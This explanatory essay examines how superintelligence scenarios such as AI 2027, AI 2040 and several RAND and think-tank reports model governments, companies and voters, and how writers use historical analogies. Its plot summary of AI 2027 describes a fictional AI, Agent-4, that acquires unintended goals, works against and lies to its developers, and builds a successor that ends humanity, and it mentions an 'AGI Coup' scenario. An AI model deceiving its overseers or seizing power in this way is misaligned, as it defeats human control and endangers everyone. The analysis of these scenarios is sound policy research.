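# How scenarios of superintelligence model governments, companies and the public

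## What a superintelligence scenario is and where human behaviour enters it

A scenario is a concrete account, with dates, of one way the future could go, written to explore or to predict. Armed forces, climate bodies and pandemic planners use them. In recent years researchers have written scenarios about superintelligence, meaning an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. These scenarios describe how AI systems approach and pass that level, and they also have to describe what people do in the meantime. Governments can regulate AI companies or take them over, companies can sell a system or keep it in-house, and voters can ignore the subject or protest about it. The writer decides which of these happen and when.

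The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario runs almost month by month through 2027 and then more loosely into the 2030s. The group aimed for predictive accuracy and wrote two endings.

### How a scenario differs from a probability forecast

A probability forecast answers a narrow question with a number. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, presents that figure alongside many others. Such forecasts don't describe who builds the machines or how a president reacts to them.

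The more questions a scenario answers, the less likely it is to be right about all of them. Suppose a story contains ten independent turning points and the writer picks an option with an 80 percent chance at each. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Real events depend on one another, so this calculation is only an illustration, but adding a detail can never make the whole account more likely. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, accepted this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail produces specific hypotheses, which have value even when a particular one is unlikely.

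When the scenario came out, the year in its title, 2027, was the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as good as people at most valuable work. Their median dates, with half the probability on either side, were somewhat later, and they have revised them since. The medians were later because AGI might arrive soon but might also take decades, and the probability given to those late dates moves the median past the most likely year.

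### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The AI Futures Project set out four milestones for the final period before superintelligence. The dates below come from the ending in which nobody slows down.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies | March 2027 |
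| Superhuman AI researcher | The same, for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

In the scenario, AI capability climbs this far in only nine months because of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability that occurs when AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. Each improvement in the systems speeds up the research that leads to the next one.

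They track the process with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and about 50 by September. They estimate that algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which AI researchers cannot speed up in the same way. At a multiplier of 10, the overall pace is therefore half of 10 plus half of 1, or about 5.5 times normal.

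Two things limit how much AI systems can speed up algorithmic progress. The first is computing power, which experiments need, so even 300,000 copies of the leading system, each thinking about 50 times faster than a human, make progress only about 50 times faster. The second is diminishing returns. If the cost of training a given model used to halve every year, progress 100 times faster would make it halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before physical limits and a lack of new ideas stopped the fall.

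Experts disagree about how AI would progress to superintelligence, and Sarma and colleagues sort them into three camps. Some, like the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, expect AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each step. Others, like the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think the feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory and out of public view. A third camp expects shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight to delay superintelligence for a decade or more after machines have taken over the research.

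Which side of the dispute is right determines how long people have to react. *AI 2027* depicts the climb over the course of 2027 but says it could plausibly go five times faster or five times slower, so it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to longer than a presidential term.

### The plot of AI 2027 and its two endings

The story centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company that starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain builds a series of systems, Agent-1 to Agent-4, and uses each for its own research before, or instead of, releasing it to customers, a practice called internal deployment. China pools its researchers and computing power around a company named DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. By September Agent-4 does AI research better than any human. It has also acquired goals that its developers never intended and is working against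 them. The developers find troubling signs but no proof. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A public backlash follows, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The committee must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 when DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the "race" ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. Quick fixes make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, officials come to depend on the new system's advice, and in 2030 an AI descended from it wipes out humanity with biological weapons and drones. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 against continuing. Outside experts join the company, catch isolated copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and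 get it shut down. OpenBrain returns to weaker systems whose reasoning humans can read, builds up from there, and reaches superintelligence in April 2028. People survive and grow rich, though a very small group controls the AIs.

The two endings share the same technical history up to the vote, including the system, the memo and the Chinese rival. Two of the ten committee members would have to change sides to reverse the result. The scenario attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears, but the leak and the backlash occur in both versions, so no event in the story decides the vote. The vote is a branch point, a moment at which a scenario splits because an actor could plausibly choose either way. It mainly affects what kind of superintelligence arrives, since the slowdown ending reaches superintelligence only four months later.

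The slowdown ending depends on more than one cautious vote. The heads of rival companies must also accept a merger, committee members who daydream about dictatorship must refrain from pursuing it, and China and the United States must sign a treaty. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They found the slowdown ending harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position.

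### The capability track and the behaviour track

Every superintelligence scenario has a capability track, which sets out what the machines can do by a given date, and a behaviour track, which sets out what people do about it. The behaviour track consists of behaviour variables, the possible actions by states, companies and the public that the writer must decide on, such as whether a government takes over a company.

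Scenario writers have much better evidence for the capability track than for the behaviour track. *AI 2027* bases its account of 2025 and 2026 largely on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. One trend it uses, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is that the length of the coding tasks AI could handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. Nobody has a comparable trend line for how firmly a White House will act. For the behaviour track, *AI 2027* relies on its writers' own judgement, feedback from more than 100 people and about 25 role-play exercises.

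Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from August 2021, shows the same imbalance. The AI Futures Project credits it with predicting AI that reasons step by step in writing, models that use more computing power when they answer, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping controls on chip exports. Only the export controls were a government's decision. One correct prediction of this kind is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for trusting a scenario that includes many decisions by presidents and committees.

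The tracks meet when a company decides what to do with a finished system. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments that forecasters often treat as one: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; later it enters widely used products; later still it measurably affects jobs, security or geopolitics. The gaps between these moments vary widely. American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself and in July 2027 releases only a cheaper, weaker version, so the public argues about a system far less capable than the one doing the research.

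Human behaviour also feeds back into AI capability. After the slowdown vote, OpenBrain's research multiplier drops from 70 with Agent-4 to about 20 with its safer replacement. Weeks later the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. A writer who adds the politics only after finishing the technical forecast will miss effects this large.

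### Behaviour as an assumption and behaviour as a response

A writer can keep a behaviour variable fixed throughout the story or let it respond to events, and *AI 2027* does both.

The AI Futures Project's scenario holds the behaviour of Congress and the courts fixed by assuming that they cannot stop OpenBrain. A footnote explains that they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too far out of the loop. The scenario keeps this assumption even after the leak. Many legislators then call stopping AI their top priority, but in the slowdown ending Congress passes payments to displaced workers.

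The White House, by contrast, responds to events. In February 2027 the President learns what Agent-2 can do, considers nationalisation (taking ownership or direct command of the company), and settles for extra security requirements in a contract. After the Chinese theft, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. In August, with AI systems now dominating AI research, officials draw up a plan to hand other companies' datacentres to OpenBrain. The leak in October leads to the Oversight Committee. A reader can see the difference between the two treatments by removing an event and asking who would have acted differently. Without the leak there would be no committee and no vote, but Congress would still do about as little.

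A scenario can legitimately fix a variable, because no scenario can let everything vary at once. The result is a conditional forecast, which holds only if the fixed assumption holds, so the assumption should be easy to see. A footnote is a poor place for an assumption that removes two of the three branches of the American government from the scenario.

Some writers build their assumptions into the design of a set of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* derives five core scenarios from two variables: whether automated research brings rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control development. Each scenario offers two paths, for ten endings in total. Other writers change an assumption and rewrite the story. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*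 (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors only one month behind, because several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

### Predictions and recommendations

A predictive scenario describes what the writer thinks will happen, and a prescriptive scenario describes what the writer thinks should happen. If a government steps in, the writer is predicting that intervention in the first kind and proposing it in the second.

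*AI 2027* is predictive. Its authors note that people sometimes blend prediction with recommendation, hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy, and say they "emphatically are not doing this". They don't recommend even the slowdown ending, because although they prefer the vote to slow down, they reject many of the choices that follow.

The AI Futures Project published its advice in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Co-author Thomas Larsen described the aim in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) as spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The scenario's authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do predict what would happen if governments did. The work is therefore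 a forecast that depends on a policy they recommend.

They chose the form because they think most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal succeeds. They call this test scenario scrutiny. It is useful for examining a policy's consequences, but less so for examining how the policy comes to be adopted, since they put that step into the story as a recommendation.

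*Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, published in June 2024, recurs in this literature. It is now a historical document, but it set a pattern for later scenarios, in which AI advances rapidly until it automates AI research, and the American national-security state then steps in. The series mixes forecast and advocacy. Sarma and colleagues cite it for the argument that highly capable systems might overcome the usual barriers to their own adoption by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job.

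Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), which also combines a forecast with policy advice. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organisations adjust slowly and regulation, liability and public opposition hold it back. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a person can hold this view and still expect very capable AI soon. The behaviour track is completely different from that of *AI 2027*, where a committee of ten has weeks to decide and legislatures and courts hardly matter. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, ordinary institutions have years to act, and their slowness helps slow AI's spread.

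### What scenarios are good and bad for

Language models drafted most of the April 2026 RAND review, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues value scenarios mainly as an aid to preparation. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI the same way, by picking plausible, consequential and demanding futures and working out responses to them. They also think narrative methods may handle abrupt changes better than trend lines do. Scenarios can help connect forecasts to decisions, too. An official told that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still does not know whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance, so they ask for conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy.

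The reviewers' warnings apply to all AGI forecasting, including scenarios. They caution planners against treating any forecast as a point estimate to optimise around. The field lacks resolved forecasts for checking its calibration, and influential models lack independent validation. Because AGI has no precedent, historical analogies are of limited value, which is a problem for writers who use them to justify how the governments in their scenarios behave. The reviewers also list reflexivity among the limits of current methods, meaning that forecasts shape what they predict. This affects the behaviour track far more directly than the capability track, because reading a published scenario can change how an official or executive acts but does not change how efficient an algorithm is.

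## Choosing the actors and listing their possible responses

An actor in a scenario is any person or body whose decisions the writer sets separately. Before deciding how anyone reacts to stronger AI, the writer has to choose the actors and list what each of them could do. Both choices limit what can happen in the story. If the courts aren't among the actors, no judge can block a presidential order, and if a government can only race or sign a treaty, it will never take over a company. Several research groups have published lists of responses that a writer can borrow, but the lists differ in which actors they include and how they sort the responses.

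### Treating a state as one actor or several

The simplest approach is to treat a country, such as the United States or China, as a single person making decisions. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), mostly does this. In one of its scenarios, China watches the American lead in AI grow, fears permanent decline, and considers threatening Taiwan. The scenario shows no disagreement within the Chinese government, but it doesn't need to in order to explain why a rival might turn to force.

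A scenario that treats a state as a single mind doesn't show how its government reaches a decision or how long that takes. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about the American response to AGI. Participants who believed that AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal processes. A state modeled as a single mind has no such processes, so nothing in the scenario stands in the way of the aggressive response.

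A scenario can instead divide the state into several actors. A president can issue orders and negotiate with foreign leaders. Agencies test AI systems, write contracts and enforce export controls. A legislature passes laws, provides money and summons witnesses. Courts can block much of this, often months later. Regions can also act on their own. California has had a law on reporting serious AI incidents since January 2026, and New York's applies from January 2027, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*.

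The AI Futures Project's scenario about competing superhuman AIs treats the White House and Congress as separate actors. After deaths linked to one company's system, protesters gather in several states and the White House puts more federal staff into oversight posts at the AI companies. Congress passes a bill that makes the companies hand their models to the Department of Energy for security evaluations and authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. Modelling the government as a single actor that tightens oversight would leave out that Congress had long been debating the bill before the deaths, which explains why it could pass it so quickly.

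If a writer divides a government into five parts with two options each, there are 32 possible national responses instead of two, and little evidence for choosing among them. The added detail can make the scenario seem better informed than it is. It can also draw attention to who outmanoeuvred whom and away from pressures that would push almost any government the same way, such as fear of a rival. Dividing a state is useful when two of its parts could plausibly favour different responses and the result of their disagreement would change how the scenario ends.

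Writers should also check whether they have divided one country into several actors but treated its rival as a single actor. *AI 2027* has an American president, a committee, a Congress and a whistleblower, while China mostly acts as a unit. A reader can easily conclude that China is more decisive, when the writer has only described it in less detail.

### Four published lists

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on preventing human extinction from AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways the world could respond to advanced AI:

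- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use them.
- **US National Project:** the American government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** private companies carry on with little regulation, much as in 2025.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them.

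Barnett and Scher rate each path low, middle or high on four dangers: loss of control over AI, misuse, war, and the world getting stuck with something like a permanent dictatorship. They rate the halt middle on permanent dictatorship and low on the other three, and the national project high on everything except misuse. These ratings depend on their belief that loss of control is the default outcome, and they openly favour the halt. Someone who expects AI to be easy to control could keep the four paths and change several of the ratings.

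Their comments on stability are more useful to a scenario writer. They have seen no credible story in which Light-Touch lasts, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters to armies and economies. Threat of Sabotage needs security at AI projects to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough for rival states to see what the projects are doing and interfere. So a writer can treat the four as phases of a story that might begin with Light-Touch and move to a national project, then to a halt after a scare.

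Pavel and colleagues drafted RAND's eight scenarios from the existing literature, tested them in 26 interviews and revised them. Each scenario combines one of two patterns of AGI development with one of four geopolitical results. Either one actor leads development or several race closely, and AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. "The New '90s", for example, has one leader and a stronger United States, and "The Wild Frontier" has many developers and weaker governments everywhere.

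The result axis sorts scenarios by how they end, so readers have to look for the actors' responses in the stories and in the assumptions printed after each one. In "The New '90s", the American government takes direct control of AI development because AI favours attackers over defenders. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", which also ends well for the United States, attack and defence stay balanced and the government lets American companies and allies spread the technology. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the axes influence each other, and that they chose scenarios for their impact without considering which were most likely. Their cast of actors is the widest of the four, though. It includes armed groups and criminals, and in "The AGI Coup" AI systems become the dominant power.

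The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, took a more mechanical route. The two variables that organise its published scenarios, speed of progress and concentration of development, are a summary of a longer list. Its researchers began with 25 factors that could change major policy decisions and cut them to nine, each of which is either true or false:

- AI agents can do ordinary office tasks reliably.
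- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.
- Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers can align AI with their own goals even when it is too capable for people to check.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others.
- Anyone can download a very powerful model.
- The American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to beat each other.
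- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have signed a binding agreement to restrict AI.

Only the last two are government responses, and whether a powerful model is available to download is partly a company's choice. The rest describe technology or who is ahead. The original list also included public backlash, defined as more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. The Centre dropped it from the nine because it saw backlash as an "upstream" cause that matters because it makes a treaty or an end to scaling more likely. Dropping it makes sense as a way to keep the nine independent, but a writer who starts from them could include a treaty without considering who demanded it.

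The shortest list comes from *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published with five plans that it calls the main ways the United States could respond, or fail to respond, to superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, sums them up:

- **Plan A, coordinated slowdown:** make a deal with China.
- **Plan B, fight China:** sabotage other countries' projects to buy time.
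- **Plan C, burn the lead:** roughly the path of *AI 2027*, with somewhat more awareness of the danger.
- **Plan D, race:** go for superintelligence as fast as possible.
- **Plan S, shut it all down.**

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the new administration carries out one of the five plans in 2029. In a discussion with readers, an AI Futures Project author explained that the short scenarios for plans such as B and S have less detail and no definite ending. The author also called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. A reader who compares the plans by how convincing their stories are will therefore favour A partly because its writers spent longer on it. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) wants other people to write competing scenarios, since nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in comparable depth.

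| List | Actors | Axes | Held fixed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher, four scenarios | States, AI companies, malicious groups | None stated; in effect, who controls AI development and whether it continues | AI soon surpasses human experts and is hard to control | Courts, investors, divisions inside governments |
| Pavel and colleagues, eight scenarios | United States, China, allies, companies, non-state groups, AGI systems | How centralised development is; who gains power | AGI is possible and transformative | Likely but less dramatic futures; courts |
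| Centre for Future Generations, five scenarios with two endings each | AI developers, American and Chinese governments, treaty members | Nine true-or-false variables | Every variable has only two values | Public backlash, job losses and economic crisis as separate variables |
| AI Futures Project, five plans | American government, with China as partner or rival; AI companies | One: American strategy towards superintelligence | In the main story, the United States adopts Plan A | Outright takeover of the companies; full stories for the other plans |

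### Who and what is missing

Countries other than the United States and China appear in these lists mainly as allies, markets or places to put datacentres. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also concentrates on the two superpowers. But Pavel and colleagues themselves point out that the United States doesn't control the supply chain for advanced chips by itself, so it needs its allies' help to keep the chips from rivals. A country that could defeat an American strategy by refusing to cooperate should be included as an actor.

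Some of these countries have begun to plan for themselves. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) treats Europe as an actor that needs its own preparedness plan. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a Canadian workshop, lists economic and military decline as a danger for nations that adopt AI too slowly, which is easy to overlook from a US perspective.

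In the reaction to *AI 2040*, one critic quoted by Mowshowitz could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of datacentres in Canada in 2030, however good the economics. Mowshowitz thought the economics would probably settle it. Neither offered evidence about Canadian voters, which a scenario writer needs in order to model Canada as an actor instead of a site for datacentres.

None of the lists includes decisions by courts or investors, though investors could halt AI development in a scenario without any politician acting. Pavel and colleagues note that if AGI doesn't earn money, private firms may be unable to raise enough capital to continue, and the American government would have to invest far more to sustain development. The Centre for Future Generations considered a global recession, which could leave developers short of funding, but set it aside for the same reason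 as public backlash.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2040* points to a different gap, the lack of any response in which the government simply takes over the AI companies. The reader argues that the Defense Production Act and past nationalisations provide the legal means, and that an election about AI would provide the motive. Candidates in the scenario keep trying out more dramatic ideas, and the reader thinks the winner would be the one with the simplest answer, a takeover. The reader also doubts that a government convinced of the danger would make a deal with China and still leave superintelligence in private hands.

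The argument about elections is speculative, since voters who dislike AI companies may not want the government to run them either. But the gap is real. Adding a sixth plan would be the wrong way to fill it, because the five plans differ in how fast the United States goes and how it treats China, and ownership is a separate question. A government could take over the companies to race, to slow down or to shut everything down. Barnett and Scher's list separates a government race from a private one, whereas under the five plans both would count as Plan D. The Centre's variable for US-China rivalry mentions nationalisation, but a $10 billion investment can also satisfy it, so it does not distinguish government from private ownership either.

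### Counting the combinations and striking some out

A writer who treats ownership as a separate variable has to combine it with the others. Suppose the writer cares about four questions. Does the American government race or slow down? Do the United States and China make and keep a deal to slow down? Do the companies stay private, or does the government take them over? Do the developers sell their strongest systems or keep them in-house? Each question has two answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations.

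| | Private, sell | Private, keep in-house | Government, sell | Government, keep in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race, no deal** | Possible | Possible | Out: secrecy | Possible |
| **Race, deal** | Out: deal | Out: deal | Out: both | Out: deal |
| **Slow, no deal** | Possible | Possible | Out: secrecy | Possible |
| **Slow, deal** | Possible | Possible | Out: secrecy | Possible |

A country can't race while keeping a deal to slow down, so the writer strikes out the whole second row, which removes four combinations. The writer might also decide that a government that took over the companies for security reasons wouldn't sell their best systems to the public. This rules out four combinations, one of which was already removed, so nine remain.

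The word "keep" matters because two countries can sign a deal and still race. In RAND's scenario "The Corked Bottle", an AI accident leads the United States and China to sign a treaty restricting AGI, and both then secretly get round it. If the writer's variable had been "the two countries sign a deal", the second row should have stayed, except for the cell that the secrecy rule also removes.

A contradiction is a safe reason to drop a combination, much safer than a feeling that nobody would choose it. Dropping the two cases in which private companies slow down without a Chinese deal, on the grounds that no country would let its companies lose their lead, would leave seven. But it would also rule out the start of the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain goes back to weaker systems before any treaty exists.

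The Centre for Future Generations had nine variables, which gave 512 combinations. Its team looked for incompatible pairs and triplets of values instead of judging each full combination. This saves a lot of work, because ruling out one pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. For instance, the team ruled out a US-China arms race without automated AI research, because it thought AI would not otherwise become a high enough security priority. That guess is debatable, because governments have raced over missiles and space without any technology that improved itself. The team also left out scenarios in which powerful models are downloadable but nobody misuses them on a large scale, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policy.

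The Centre excluded cases that combine a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. This combination is contradictory only under the unstated assumption that the front-runner is American, since a company a year ahead of everyone can't be less than a year ahead of China. If the front-runner were Chinese, the leading American developer would count as "less than a year ahead", so the rule also removes a Chinese victory in the race.

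After these eliminations, the Centre grouped what was left into ten storylines and sent drafts to outside experts from universities, civil society and government. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some of the experts suggested a long, tense standoff instead, so the published arms-race scenario has both endings.

### From a set of scenarios to a list of capabilities

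A set of scenarios can also show what a government needs to be able to do. Mengesha and colleagues apply capability-based planning, which defence and homeland security planners already use, to AI. They think governments rely too much on ranking risks by likelihood and preparing for those at the top of the list. Pandemic influenza headed the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19.

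They start with a library of scenarios chosen to differ as much as possible. It covers four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class they choose three two-valued axes, such as whether someone intends the harm, which gives eight combinations to fill. Fixing the axes in advance makes the library's bias visible. In an older American set of 15 national planning scenarios, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it.

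Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "computing power". The full grid pairs 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios. For each pair, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the capability meets a need in the scenario, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and its harmful side effects, each from 1 to 3.

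A government can apply different decision rules to the same grid. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability meets a need and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. An insurance rule counts only globally catastrophic or existential scenarios, and requires the capability to be effective and have no substitute. None of the rules uses the probability of a scenario.

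The team has so far rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and calls the results illustrative. All but one of the 13 generally needed preparation. Existing institutions could handle parts of the biological and cyber crises but were much weaker against loss of control and concentration of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government missing any one of them would fail.

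Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system qualified in 32 percent. If the broader pattern holds in a full set of ratings, governments could begin with coordination before agreeing on which future is most likely. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which working relationships with AI companies and allies already exist, both of which require few resources.

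The method still treats the government as one competent actor. It can show that a state needs the power to shut down a datacentre, but not whether a court would allow it or whether two agencies would fight over it. It also doesn't measure which capabilities any particular country has. Cutting off an AI system's computing power is easier for the country where the computers are, so a middle power could need the same capability as the United States but have to ask Washington to use it.

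## Using history to set expectations

After listing what a government or company could do, a scenario writer still has to judge what it is likely to do. Most base that judgement on past events. They might argue that the American government took charge of nuclear weapons and will therefore take charge of superintelligence, or that workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines found new work and will do so again. Such comparisons are hard to avoid, because the only evidence of how presidents, firms and voters behave comes from the past. They vary widely in quality, and a reader can judge one only if the writer spells out the steps in the argument.

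### The steps of an analogy

*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992), a study of the American decisions on Vietnam, describes how officials reason from an earlier crisis to a current one. If the two crises share a feature, officials conclude that the current one will have the same outcome as the earlier one.

In one of Khong's examples, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers met on 21 July 1965 to discuss whether to send 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against it. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, replied by recalling Munich, the 1938 conference at which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He reasoned that Western indolence (X) at Munich (A) had led to a world war (Y), so the West's indolence over Vietnam (B) would lead to another.

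An analogy can point to a shared feature that didn't cause the outcome. It supports a prediction only if the feature did help cause the outcome, and if no difference between the two cases would stop it from doing so again. To test an analogy, a writer lists the features that the cases share and those that differ, then works out which of them drove the outcome, a step missing from most bad analogies.

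*Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy* (Record, 1998) compares Munich with Vietnam. Giving way to Hitler in 1938 was disastrous because he led a powerful state, wanted far more territory than he admitted, and was reckless and impatient. North Vietnam was fighting primarily a civil war over who would govern the south, in a place of minor strategic importance to the United States. Both cases involved a hostile dictatorship and hesitant democracies, but they differed in the conditions that turned hesitation into a world war. Record still thinks the lesson of Munich holds for a powerful aggressor seeking to dominate a region or the world, and that it served the United States well when it chose to contain the Soviet Union.

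An analogy can also mislead when the likeness is real and relevant. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) recounts how two army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill in 1976 with a flu strain similar to the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 42 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when officials stopped the programme over fears that the vaccine was causing a rare neurological disease. The likeness to the 1918 strain was a reason to worry, but it didn't settle whether the virus would spread beyond the base, and the pandemic never came.

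Vaccinating may still have been sensible, since even an unlikely pandemic can be worth preparing for. But a scenario writer needs a stronger analogy to make a prediction than an official needs to take precautions.

### How officials use the past

The Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a history course to mid-career officials, and in *Thinking in Time* (1986) they collected cases of governments using history well and badly. A review in The New York Review of Books describes one from the Korean War. In 1949 President Harry Truman's National Security Council agreed that Korea had little strategic value. When North Korea invaded the South a year later, Truman saw the aggression of the 1930s happening again and sent troops. Neustadt and May support that decision, but they argue that the analogy, properly drawn, justified only driving the invaders out and restoring the border,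 which the League of Nations had failed to do for the victims of the 1930s. Truman went further and ordered his forces into North Korea, and China entered the war.

McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, made a different mistake in 1965. He wrote a memo asking whether France's defeat in Vietnam was a useful guide to America's prospects there, and found almost no similarities. France had been fighting an unpopular war to defend a colony, with an unstable government and half a million troops in the field. But Bundy had compared France in 1954, on the edge of defeat, with the United States at the start of its war. France in 1950 or 1951, before its heaviest losses, would have looked much more like the United States in 1965, and France in 1954 could have served as a warning of what America might look like by 1968. A writer who compares AI with nuclear physics also has to choose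 a date, because universities did most of the research in 1939 and the army was running it by 1945.

*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes some simple exercises that Neustadt and May offer officials. Before deciding anything, officials should write down what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When somebody brings up a past case, they should list how it resembles the present one and how it differs, and May advised further discussion unless they could find at least three of each. They should also put odds on the outcomes they expect and ask what new evidence would change their minds. Bundy's memo would have failed May's rule because it listed many differences and hardly any similarities.

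The book's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. John F. Kennedy's advisers used few analogies and examined the ones they used. Comparing an American air strike on Cuba to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy not to order the strike. The group dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade as less helpful.

Scholars disagree about how much historical analogies affect what governments do. Khong drew on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to argue that leaders use analogies to decide what to do, as well as to defend what they have already chosen. Record gives more weight to domestic politics, and thinks that Johnson's fear of looking soft on communism mattered as much as anything else in the decision to fight in Vietnam. Both explanations can be true of the same president, but they suggest different ways of writing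 a president into a scenario. If Khong is right, a scenario writer should ask which past events the officials in the story would have in mind, even if the writer thinks those events are poor guides. In 1956 the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, saw another Hitler in Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, who had just seized the Suez Canal. President Dwight Eisenhower, though a close ally of Britain, did not see Nasser that way, and put pressure on Britain and France until they withdrew from Egypt.

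### Experiments with structured analogies

People often stop looking for historical cases once they find one that supports what they already expect. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives the example of an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved it after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales, though that port had not been operating long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

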